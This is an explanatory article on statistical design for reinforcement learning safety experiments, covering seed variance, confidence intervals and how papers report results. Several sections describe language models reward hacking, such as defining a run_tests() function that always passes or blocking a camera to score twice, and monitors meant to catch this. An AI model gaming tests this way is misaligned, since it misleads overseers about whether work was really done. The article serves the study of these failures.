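# Designing reinforcement learning safety experiments that can detect effects despite seed variance

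## What a safety intervention experiment compares, and what a seed changes

In a reinforcement learning safety experiment, researchers train some models with a change meant to make them behave better, train others without it, and compare how the two groups behave. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes its aim as a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Two training runs with identical settings can still produce different behaviour, because training uses random numbers throughout. A few runs with the change may therefore differ from a few without it by chance alone, and the design of the experiment determines whether researchers can tell chance from a real effect.

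A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action, and in current systems it is a neural network. In each episode, the agent attempts the task once. A program or another model scores the attempt with a reward, and an optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. For a language model, an episode is often a single answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the model writes completions to prompts, a reward model scores them, and the optimiser takes a step using the scores, often thousands of times. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 training steps, each with 8 prompts and 8 sampled answers per prompt. It used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the others to the same prompt. A run is one complete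 training of this kind, from starting weights to final policy.

A training-time safety intervention changes something in that loop or in what comes before it. Some interventions add a penalty. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lowered a coding model's reward when a monitor found signs of reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task, for instance by rewriting the tests. Other interventions change the prompt or the data. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately rewarded models for dangerous advice, then tested whether a special system prompt during training, or documents fed to the model before RL, would keep that behaviour out of ordinary use. Other researchers filter the training data or constrain what the policy may do. Each condition of the experiment is an arm, and the quantity researchers compare across arms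 is the endpoint. For a coding agent, a natural endpoint is the share of test problems on which the finished model cheats.

### What the seed fixes

A computer generates random numbers by turning a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that only looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. In an RL run, that sequence determines the initial weights (where training starts from scratch), the order of the data and the sampled actions. Language model training usually starts from existing weights, so the seed controls less. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it set only the starting values of some small added matrices and the order of the training examples. Scores still varied from seed to seed, with roughly twice the variance that came from the benchmark's finite set of questions. RL adds the sampling of answers, and chance differences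 early in training can compound. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that an RL agent generates its own training data, and the quality of that data depends on what the agent learned earlier.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, eight numbers that should sum to zero give 102 different totals depending on their order. Parallel hardware may change that order between runs, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* cites evidence that RL amplifies tiny numerical mismatches into unstable, unrepeatable training. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two separate RL runs of an 8-billion-parameter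 model produced identical curves with deterministic software. Determinism slows training, however. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, from the documentation of the widely used training library verl, puts the typical loss of throughput at 10 to 30 per cent, and more when a reward model must also be deterministic.

### The quantity to estimate

Patterson and colleagues borrow a distinction from animal research. A psychologist who times one rat in a maze learns about that rat; to learn about the breed, she needs many rats. In the same way a training method produces a whole population of possible agents, one for each seed, and a claim about the method is a claim about the population. Write $Y_1(s)$ for the true endpoint of a run with the intervention on seed $s$, and $Y_0(s)$ for the true endpoint of a run without it. The experiment is after

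$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s[Y_1(s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[Y_0(s)],$$

the difference between the two arms' averages, each taken over all the seeds that the researchers might have used. Where the endpoint is a cheating rate, a negative $\Delta$ means that the intervention helps on average.

A company that releases a model releases one draw from that population. It should examine that model closely, but finding no problems does not prove that the method works, since the seed may have been lucky. Even a method that does well on average may produce a bad model next time.

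The distinction also determines what counts as one observation. For a claim about a training method, the unit of analysis is the run, however many questions are used to evaluate it. More questions reduce evaluation noise, which is the error in the score of fixed weights that comes from testing on a finite set of questions, but they don't reduce the variance between seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) warns against a similar miscount in network research, where a student simulates a million packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million, even though the run is only one experimental unit.

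With one run per arm, the effect of the intervention cannot be separated from the effect of the seed. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak up in a conversation. The model scored 0.536 before any RL, 0.520 after RL with a reward for accuracy, and 0.549 after RL with a reward that also favoured dependence on its own written reasoning. When they repeated an objective on several seeds, the scores varied by about as much as these three differ, so they treated all three as indistinguishable.

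### Three runs per arm: an invented example

Suppose a team trains a coding model six times, three without an intervention and three with it, and tests each finished model on enough problems to make evaluation noise negligible. The numbers below are made up and are all percentages or percentage points.

| Arm | Cheating rate of each run | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
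| Without intervention | 5, 10, 60 | 25 | 30.4 | 17.6 |
| With intervention | 0, 5, 40 | 15 | 21.8 | 12.6 |

The mean cheating rate falls from 25 to 15, but the runs vary too much to establish that the intervention cut cheating by two fifths. The standard deviation measures how far single runs scatter around their mean. The sum of the runs' squared distances from their mean, divided by one less than the number of runs, gives the variance, and the standard deviation is its square root. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, measures how much the mean would vary if the team repeated the whole arm on new seeds. For the difference between two independent arms, the squared standard errors add, so here the standard error is $\sqrt{17.6^2 + 12.6^2} \approx 21.6$ points, about twice the difference itself.

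A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. Its half-width is the standard error times a multiplier, which is large when there are few runs because the scatter must also be estimated from those runs. Patterson and colleagues give multipliers of 4.303 for the mean of three runs and 2.262 for ten, against 1.96 for very many. For the untreated arm, the interval is 25 ± 76, which includes impossible cheating rates below zero and above 100. The formula also assumes that outcomes are roughly bell-shaped, which 5, 10 and 60 give little reason to believe. For the difference, both arms contribute to the estimate of scatter, so the multiplier is 2.776. The interval runs from a fall of 70 points to a rise of 50, so the result is compatible with the intervention nearly eliminating cheating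 or making it much worse.

A reshuffling test leads to the same conclusion without a formula. If the intervention did nothing, the six results would be six draws from one population, and their labels would be arbitrary. There are 20 ways to split six results into two arms of three, and 12 of them produce a gap of 10 points or more in either direction. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no true effect, is therefore 0.6. Researchers usually report an effect only when the p-value falls below a significance level chosen beforehand, commonly 0.05. This test can't reach that level with three runs per arm, because even if the model had cheated less in every treated run than in every untreated one, 2 of the 20 splits would be as extreme, giving a p-value of 0.1.

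An experiment can produce two kinds of error. One is a false positive, which is a reported effect that does not exist. The significance level caps how often this happens when the intervention does nothing and the test's assumptions hold. Henderson and colleagues produced a false positive by training the same algorithm ten times with the same settings on a simulated running task and splitting the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), though only the seeds differed. The p-value is not the chance that a reported effect is false. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which, under sensible assumptions, that chance is as high as 26 per cent for a result at p = 0.05.

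A false negative is a real effect that the test misses, and power is the probability of avoiding one for an effect of a given size. Suppose the intervention lowers cheating by 10 points and runs vary as much as those in the table. The standard t-test, which avoids the reshuffling test's limit by assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve, then has a power of 6 or 7 per cent. It would flag an intervention that does nothing 5 per cent of the time, so a working intervention was hardly more likely to produce a positive result than a useless one. The team could have known this before running the experiment. The apparent benefit also depends on a single run. If the untreated run that scored 60 per cent had scored 10, the untreated arm would have averaged 8 per cent and the intervention would have looked harmful.

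### More runs, or less noise in each comparison

The team could train more models, but the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With twelve runs per arm, the standard error would be about 10.8 points, still larger than the effect in question, and each run requires training a language model from start to finish.

The alternative is to reduce the noise in each comparison. Suppose the runs in the table had shared seeds, so that 5 goes with 0, 10 with 5 and 60 with 40, and each shared seed had made both runs in its pair similarly lucky or unlucky. The falls within pairs would be 5, 5 and 20 points. Their mean is still 10, but its standard error is 5 instead of 21.6. Three pairs are still too few (the interval runs from a fall of 31.5 points to a rise of 11.5), but pairing reduces the error without extra training. People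 who simulate queues, factories and stock levels developed a family of such methods, because they control the random numbers in their simulations and can reuse, group or correct for them. An RL experimenter has the same control in principle, but whether it still reduces noise after thousands of updates, each dependent on the last, is an empirical question.

### Why safety endpoints are harder than average reward

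Most advice on RL experiments concerns average reward, but safety endpoints are usually harder to estimate, partly because failures can be rare. On a small navigation task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of runs of a standard algorithm, DQN, did very badly while the rest did well. At that rate, an experiment with ten runs has about a 60 per cent chance of including no such failures, and one with three runs has an 86 per cent chance. An experimenter who misses them will overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. Discarding outlying runs, a common remedy for noisy averages, makes this worse because it removes the failures a safety researcher would want to know about. Some of the failed agents in Patterson and colleagues' tests had learned to jump off a cliff at once in every episode.

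Runs can also split into good and bad with little in between. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, runs of the same model began to turn bad several hundred steps apart, and some never did within the 2,000 steps. An average over such runs mixes models at different stages of the same transition and may not describe any of them. The models' ability to follow formatting instructions, however, rose steadily in every run. Such a study can therefore have plenty of seeds for its capability result but far too few for its safety result.

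The experiment also has to report capability, because a model can score perfectly on safety by being useless. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small-scale test of a method against reward hacking, notes that the absence of hacking in some of its runs may partly reflect too little training, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Jiang and colleagues therefore report honest, correct solutions alongside the cheating share. Krishnamachari recommends naming one primary metric before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones whether or not they favor the method. The experiment also needs enough runs to detect a drop in capability, because seed noise can hide a loss as easily as a gain. Finding no significant drop with three runs per arm is weak evidence that capability did not drop.

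## How deep RL and safety studies report their results

Like papers on deep RL (RL with neural networks), studies of safety interventions tend to report an average over a few runs, sometimes with an error bar. Critics have warned since at least 2017 that such averages mislead, and have proposed better summaries. But those summaries suit average reward over many tasks, and one of the most popular can hide the runs that a safety researcher most needs to see.

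### Ten identical runs in two groups

Henderson and colleagues produced their false positive by splitting ten runs of TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, into two groups of five. The runs were on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The groups' average learning curves were so far apart that a reader could have taken them for two different algorithms. The paper reported t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference, so the groups' averages were about nine standard errors apart.

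Those two numbers can't both come from one comparison of ten final scores. With five runs in each group, a t of 9.09 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002, nearly a hundred times smaller than the one in the paper. The caption describes an average t-test across the whole of training, which suggests that Henderson and colleagues compared the groups at many points along the curves and averaged the results. An average of many p-values does not have the same error rate as a single p-value. The points along a curve are also correlated, because a run that is ahead after a million steps is usually still ahead a little later. Comparing more points therefore doesn't increase the number of independent runs, which was ten. A sound test would compare the two groups using one number per run, chosen in advance, such as the average reward over the last 100 episodes, which is the measure in the same paper's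 tables.

The result also depends on how the runs are split. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and the split that puts the five best runs together usually looks significant, with a t-statistic of around 4 if the scores are normally distributed. A valid test on a randomly chosen split would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 5 per cent of the time. So the experiment shows how far apart two averages of five runs can be, but not how often they are that far apart. Henderson and colleagues also criticised reporting only the best few of many runs and averaging fewer than five runs, both of which make the problem worse.

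### How many runs papers report

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that five or fewer runs had been common since deep RL researchers adopted Atari video games as a benchmark. Researchers do so few because even five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, counted the runs in deep RL papers at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the 18 papers that used MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot-like bodies, 11 used three to five runs and only 3 used more than ten. They also trained four standard algorithms 30 times each on a hopping task. The scores typically clustered around several values, so an average of three or five runs depends heavily on which clusters those runs fall into. *AdaStop*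 proposes a test that adds runs until the answer is clear.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) audits 42 language-model papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps of a long answer or task earned the reward. It finds evidence of repeated training in 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents, meaning models that act over many turns. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, and the audit records only whether a paper repeats training, while Mathieu and colleagues counted how many times. Still, about three quarters of the papers show no evidence of repeated training, let alone the three to five runs that critics of deep RL consider too few.

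Researchers who don't report error bars usually cite the cost of a run. In its 2021 checklist, the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked authors whether they report error bars, and many papers now print their answers to such questions. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) answers no, citing a limited computing budget, and adds that its evaluation resembles that of earlier influential work. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check each answer.) *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) says that studies of this kind rarely report error bars. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) says that repeating every run across three base models and four training methods would be too expensive. It samples 16 answers per question for some of its models, which reduces evaluation noise but leaves the seed variance unknown.

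Cost is a constraint, but it doesn't make unrepeated results more reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on RL for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between its own seeds. It calculates that with this much noise, a researcher would need about a hundred seeds per arm to establish a gain of 2 points, which is the size of many published results.

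### Bootstrap intervals, interquartile means and profiles

Agarwal and colleagues accepted that most researchers could do only three to ten runs per task and asked how to report those runs honestly. Their method starts with a table of $M \times N$ scores, obtained by training an algorithm $N$ times on each of $M$ tasks. They rescale the scores to make the tasks comparable. For Atari games, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an average human.

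The bootstrap estimates how much a summary would vary with new runs by resampling the existing ones. For each task, it draws $N$ scores at random from that task's $N$, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. The bootstrap is stratified, meaning it samples each task separately, so scores from an easy game can't replace scores from a hard one. The summary is then calculated from the resampled scores, and the process is repeated thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results forms the confidence interval.

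Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing results with the interquartile mean. A researcher pools all the scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. An ordinary mean can depend mostly on one or two games with enormous scores, while the median could stay the same even if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to extreme scores than the ordinary mean and reflects more of the scores than the median. It also varies less than the median from one small set of runs to the next.

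Their third tool, the performance profile, shows the whole distribution. For every threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of all the scores in the table that lie above $\tau$:

$$\text{profile}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of scores above } \tau}{M \times N}.$$

One extraordinary run can shift the curve at any point by no more than its own share of the total, $1/(MN)$.

Agarwal and colleagues tested these tools by training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drawing small sets of runs from the results. Estimating a median precisely took 50 to 100 runs, while interquartile means had much narrower intervals. The bootstrap intervals contained the true value about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three. They also advise against significance tests, because readers tend to take "not significant" to mean "no effect", and because a trivial difference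 becomes significant with enough data.

Researchers have adopted these recommendations. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration in RL, reports interquartile means and stratified bootstrap intervals from five seeds and describes this as the accepted way to get statistically significant results in RL. This claim goes beyond the evidence, which supports using the intervals with about ten or more runs on a benchmark of 26 games.

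Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were more pessimistic about the same intervals. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small classic tasks, about 334,000 times per combination, and treated the results as the truth. Then they drew small samples and counted how often the bootstrap intervals missed. Depending on how they weighted the tasks, the intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 runs per combination. Part of the gap probably comes from their stricter standard, which required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. This makes each interval depend on extreme outcomes that a small sample seldom contains.

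A safety experiment often has just one environment, so researchers can't pool scores across tasks, and with three runs the bootstrap has only three scores to resample. The chance that a resample contains only the lowest score is 1 in 27, or 3.7 per cent, and the same is true of the highest. A 95 per cent interval leaves out only 2.5 per cent at each end, so it runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are distributed symmetrically around the true mean, all three fall on the same side of it one time in four, so the supposed 95 per cent interval contains the true mean only 75 per cent of the time. If none of the three models cheats, the interval for the cheating rate is 0 to 0.

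Error bars from a few runs are themselves noisy. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, where agents must respect constraints while they earn reward, trained its methods on 20 seeds in each of eight environments. With three seeds, the curves overlapped too much to rank the methods. On average, the half-width of the error bars fell from about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Yet in two environments the error bars were wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. Stopping at three seeds in those environments would have produced a poor estimate with a misleadingly narrow error bar.

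### What the interquartile mean hides

Suppose a team trains ten models with an intervention. Two of them cheat on 90 per cent of problems, and the other eight never cheat. The mean cheating rate is 18 per cent, but the interquartile mean is 0, because it drops the top and bottom quarters of the models and both cheating models are in the top quarter. The table compares this arm with two other invented ones, with all figures in percentages.

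| Cheating rates of ten runs | Mean | Interquartile mean | Share of runs that cheat more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 0, two at 90 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| All ten at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten at 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The interquartile mean drops extreme scores, so it can give the same result for a method that produces a badly misbehaving model one time in five as for a method that never does. Dropping extremes suits a benchmark where the outlier is one game with an extreme score, but not a search for rare failures. Jordan and colleagues similarly used the ordinary mean because anyone who wants reliable algorithms needs a measure that includes the worst outcomes.

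Agarwal and colleagues' other two tools work better here. The bootstrap interval around the interquartile mean runs from 0 to 45, because resamples with as many as five cheating runs are not very rare, so readers can see from the interval, but not from the 0, that some runs may have gone badly. The performance profile also shows the bad runs. The table's last column gives one point on this profile, the value at a threshold of 50 per cent. No single column separates all three arms, though, and with ten runs per arm it is easy to print all ten results.

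### A reward hacking benchmark with three runs per arm

In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda published *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to solve LeetCode programming problems. A function called run_tests() checks each solution, but a model can replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests() that always passes. The prompt mentions the function but not this loophole. Before training, the model used the loophole or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers.

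Each run consisted of 200 steps of GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt and 256 answers per step, and took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. Runs that also recorded the model's internal activations needed a fifth GPU and cost about $60 each. Every arm had three seeds. One arm trained without the loophole, and another trained with it but had no protection. In most of the others, a monitor checked answers for hacking, and the researchers either subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer or removed flagged answers from training. Some monitors used perfectly accurate labels of which answers were hacks, and some used deliberately degraded versions of those labels. Others used a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) or a second language model as judge. The remaining arms used inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt encourages the hack during training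 and is absent at test time.

Without protection, the trained models hacked on about 79 per cent of test attempts, against roughly 0 per cent for models never exposed to the loophole. A penalty based on the perfect monitor brought the rate back to about 0, and screening with the same monitor left it at 0.9 per cent. Under weaker monitors, most runs either stayed clean or reached a hacking rate of 40 to 60 per cent. With a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, for example, the penalty arm averaged 15 per cent hacking because one of its three runs hacked. Screening with the language model judge failed in two runs out of three. Inoculation prompting varied even more, with low hacking rates in some runs and almost complete learning of the hack in others.

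With outcomes like these, an arm's average mostly reflects how many of its runs started hacking. If the researchers had trained only one of the three models behind the 15 per cent, they would have had a two in three chance of seeing a complete success. They conclude that one run per intervention would often have misled them. They also report that some of the failures they analysed, such as a penalty too small to outweigh the reward from hacking, appeared in only one or two runs.

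Three seeds are also too few for some of the comparisons in the post. It concludes that penalties suppress hacking better than screening does. Each method had 15 runs (five versions of the monitor with three seeds each), and hacking exceeded 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. If the method made no difference, five such runs would split at least this unevenly about one time in three. The counts therefore add little support for the conclusion, though it may well be right, and the post offers a plausible mechanism for it (a penalty actively discourages hacking, while screening only withholds the reward).

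### Test problems are not training runs

Many charts in *Steering RL Training* use stars to mark significance at the 0.01 level, and the meaning of the stars depends on what the test treated as a sample. The post describes a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs is large compared with its standard error. Before the test, the researchers averaged 30 scores for each problem, from three training seeds and ten sampled answers per seed. The pairs therefore appear to be problems, so the sample size would be the number of test problems, which is over 100, although each arm contains only three trained models.

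Such a test can show that the three models in one arm hack more often than the three in the other on problems of this kind. It can't support a claim about the training method, because it doesn't account for how much the runs vary.

The error can be very large when outcomes are all or nothing. For example, two arms might use exactly the same method, with each run having a one in three chance of reaching a 50 per cent hacking rate and otherwise never hacking. With three runs per arm, the arms end up with different numbers of hacking models about two times in three. Their averages then differ by at least 17 points, which is almost certain to be significant over 100 or more problems. A test with a stated error rate of 1 per cent would therefore give a false positive in about 66 per cent of these experiments.

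Counting runs gives a very different answer. If one run out of three rises above zero and the other two stay at zero, the average over runs is exactly one standard error above zero, however large the rise. With three runs, that gives a p-value of 0.42. The 15 per cent average under the 90 per cent monitor is roughly such a case, so those three runs alone can't show that the method does worse than a perfect one. The test isn't needed for the benchmark's largest contrast, because every unprotected run the researchers observed learned to hack.

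Elsewhere in the same post, the researchers used the run as the unit of analysis for capability, as they should also have done for safety. They plotted each run's final coding performance against its monitor's accuracy and estimated that screening reduces performance by 2.3 percentage points less than penalties do, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 4.3. Each point is one trained model, so the interval reflects variation between runs.

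*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains language models on random rewards to learn about their existing abilities. It states that its 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 training seeds. It averages the checkpoints within each run before comparing runs, so that points on the same learning curve do not count as separate evidence. Some of its comparisons use 32 seeds. It also tightens its significance thresholds to account for 290 tests, since about 14 of them would give p < 0.05 by chance if no effect existed.

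### From one run to fifty

Published practice in 2026 varies widely in rigor, and the learned-approval results in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* are near the low end. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, limits how far ahead an agent plans and relies on an overseer that considers long-term effects when approving actions. In the test environment, the agent should put a ball in a box, but it can block a camera and score twice. The original MONA work averaged ten trials of about a million training steps. The extension, which replaces the perfect overseer with a learned one, ran pilots of 768 to 3,072 steps and reports the best run from a sweep over several settings. That run never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original method with a perfect overseer. The best of many runs usually overstates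 how well a method performs, which was Henderson and colleagues' complaint about selected trials. The paper does present these results as pilots rather than as conclusive evidence.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) used six runs per arm and reports the result of each. It compares models rewarded using a language model's list of acceptable answers with models rewarded using a reference list. The share of valid answers ranged from 0.694 to 0.764 in one arm and from 0.904 to 0.914 in the other. Because every run in the second arm scored higher than every run in the first, a reshuffling test gives a p-value of 0.002. The researchers added the last three seeds after the first three because the test can't reach significance with three per arm. Adding runs after seeing results can inflate the false positive rate, but a gap this wide hardly depends on that decision, and readers can check this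 in the full table.

Small agents take little compute to train, so studies can run many more seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each variant of its agents on the same 50 seeds. Even 50 seeds cannot rule out rare failures. When all 50 runs reach the later phase of a task, the paper's 95 per cent interval for the chance that a new run will reach it still extends down to 92.9 per cent.

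For language models, a follow-up to the December benchmark shows how a moderate increase in the number of seeds can help. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran every experiment on ten seeds and doubled the length of the coding runs to 400 steps. Their main safety outcome in the coding environment is the percentage of runs that end up hacking. This treats each run as the unit of analysis, which suits a behaviour that is usually all or nothing. In a medical chat environment, where the model already hacks at times before training, they report the average hacking rate instead. Without a monitor, 100 per cent of coding runs hacked when the training problems were hard and 60 per cent when they were easier. If 60 per cent is the true rate for the easier problems, there is about a 22 per cent chance that all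 three runs in a three-seed study would hack, which would make the two sets of problems look equally bad.

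## Separating the sources of variation between runs

Ten seeds helped Wong, Engels and Nanda because their coding runs differed mainly in whether the model learned to hack. In another experiment, the same compute might be more useful for something other than extra seeds. If scores vary because each model answered only a few test questions, researchers should test the existing models again, which takes far less compute than training new ones. A small pilot can show where the variation comes from if it repeats each step that involves chance.

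### Four components of one score

Take a single arm, and let $y_{sir}$ be the result when the model trained on seed $s$ attempts test item $i$ for the $r$-th time, for instance 1 if it cheats and 0 if it doesn't. An item may be a coding problem, a prompt or the map of a small game. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, borrows a model that statisticians have long used for exam scores and ratings, the crossed random-effects model:

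$$y_{sir} = \mu + a_s + b_i + (ab)_{si} + e_{sir}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The seed effect $a_s$ raises or lowers a model's results on every item, and the item effect $b_i$ raises or lowers every model's results on one item. The interaction $(ab)_{si}$ covers items that a particular model finds easier or harder than the other models do. What remains, $e_{sir}$, is evaluation noise, the luck of one attempt with the weights fixed. "Crossed" means that every model attempts every item, and "random effects" means that the seeds and items are samples from larger populations. Each effect has its own variance, and the variance of the arm's mean over $n_s$ seeds, $n_i$ items and $n_r$ attempts at each item is

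$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{item}}}{n_s n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_i n_r} \left[ + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n_i} \right].$$

Each term shrinks only when a number in its denominator grows. More attempts reduce only the noise term, while more seeds reduce every term except the last. The term in brackets applies only to claims about items outside the test set. When both arms use the same fixed test set, the difficulty of its items cancels in the difference between arms.

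To estimate the components, researchers evaluate each finished model several times on the same items and compute mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom. With $MS_S$ for seeds, $MS_{SI}$ for the interaction and $MS_E$ for repeated attempts,

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} = MS_E, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{item}} = \frac{MS_{SI} - MS_E}{n_r}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} = \frac{MS_S - MS_{SI}}{n_i n_r}.$$

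The formula for the item component has the same form as the one for the seed component, with $MS_I$ in place of $MS_S$ and $n_s n_r$ as the denominator. Each formula subtracts from an observed spread the amount that the finer sources would have produced by themselves. An estimate can be negative when the true component is small, and by convention negative estimates are reported as zero.

A shortcut is to evaluate each run only twice. Half the average squared difference between a run's two scores estimates the variance that evaluation adds to a single score. Subtracting this from the variance of single scores across runs estimates the variance due to real differences between the models on that test set.

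The memory-free agent in Reveron-Fonseca's study succeeded in about 59 per cent of episodes, and its components were 0.0032 for seed, 0.0911 for map, 0.0184 for seed × map and 0.1313 for noise. They add up to 0.244. Any yes-or-no outcome with that success rate has a variance of about 0.242 (0.59 × 0.41), so the information is in how the total divides. For ten seeds, 64 maps and one attempt at each map,

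$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{0.0032}{10} + \frac{0.0184}{640} + \frac{0.1313}{640} \approx 0.00055,$$

which gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. For a claim about new maps, the variance rises by 0.0911/64, and the standard error becomes 4.4 points. The table compares this design with three more expensive ones.

| Seeds | Maps | Attempts per map | Standard error, these maps (points) | Standard error, new maps (points) |
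|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 64 | 3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 64 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 256 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Noise is the largest component of the variance in a single episode's result, about 40 times the seed component. In the arm's mean, the seed component is larger than the noise, because the formula divides noise by 640 and the seed component by only 10. Extra seeds hardly help when estimating performance on new maps, because 64 maps would leave a standard error of 3.8 points even with unlimited seeds.

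### Sixty training runs on a laptop

These numbers come from a task in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. An agent on a 7 × 7 grid has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball, and sees only a 5 × 5 patch in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca compared an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, with an MLP, a simpler network with no memory. Both trained on the same 30 seeds for 200,000 steps each. The trained agents played 64 test maps once, then three more times with fresh random numbers for choosing actions. Training and re-evaluating all 60 agents took about six and a half hours on a laptop.

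The LSTM succeeded in 84.0 per cent of test episodes and the MLP in 58.9 per cent, a gap of 25 points (95 per cent interval 21 to 30). The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one. Evaluation noise made up 16 per cent of the variance between LSTM scores, 37 per cent of the variance between MLP scores and 25 per cent of the variance in the gap between two agents on the same seed. Most of the variance therefore came from real differences between trained agents, which more testing could not have removed.

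The results were quite different when the same training runs were summarised as yes or no. Researchers often report whether an agent "acquired" a task, which here required two consecutive validation scores of at least 75 per cent. Of the 30 LSTM agents, 26 met this criterion, while none of the MLP agents did. But when Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints with new random numbers, the yes-or-no result changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, and evaluation noise accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in that result. Each validation score came from one attempt at each of 32 maps. If those maps are like the test maps, evaluation noise alone gives a trained LSTM's score a standard error of about 5 points, so whether an agent near the threshold passes depends largely on chance.

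The next table shows how many seeds per agent a paired test needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap, using the standard sample size formula. The figures in brackets are for three evaluations per run instead of one.

| Endpoint | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 43 (36) | 11 (9) | 3 (3) |
| Area under the learning curve | 9 (8) | 3 (2) | 2 (2) |
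| Task acquired, yes or no | 369 (183) | 93 (46) | 24 (12) |

The rows measure different gaps. A ten-point gap in final success is a difference in how often the agents succeed, while a ten-point gap in acquisition is a difference in the share of seeds that pass the rule. The area under the curve needs few seeds because it averages over all of training, but it mixes how fast an agent learns with how well it ends up. Still, converting a good continuous score to pass or fail can require eight or nine times as many runs. The same can happen when safety researchers count a run as "hacking" above some threshold. The count is reliable if runs finish near 0 or well above the threshold, but unreliable if many finish close to it.

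More seeds, more test items and more evaluations therefore address different sources of variation. More seeds help when the trained models really differ, as they did in final success. Repeated evaluations take little compute and help when the same weights give different answers each time. Three evaluations per run halve the number of seeds needed for the acquisition verdict, but only reduce the number needed for final success from eleven to nine. The number of test items limits any claim about situations outside the test set. To estimate the gap to within 5 points, Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds for the 64 test maps but 178 for maps in general, where adding maps would help more than adding seeds.

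These results come from one small task, one training algorithm and networks with about 3,000 and 11,000 parameters. The 76 per cent figure for the verdict is also rough, because the interval for its seed component includes zero. A precisely measured gap can also be misinterpreted. In the second part of the study, an MLP of the LSTM's size that received the current time step came within 3.3 points of the LSTM, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the time.

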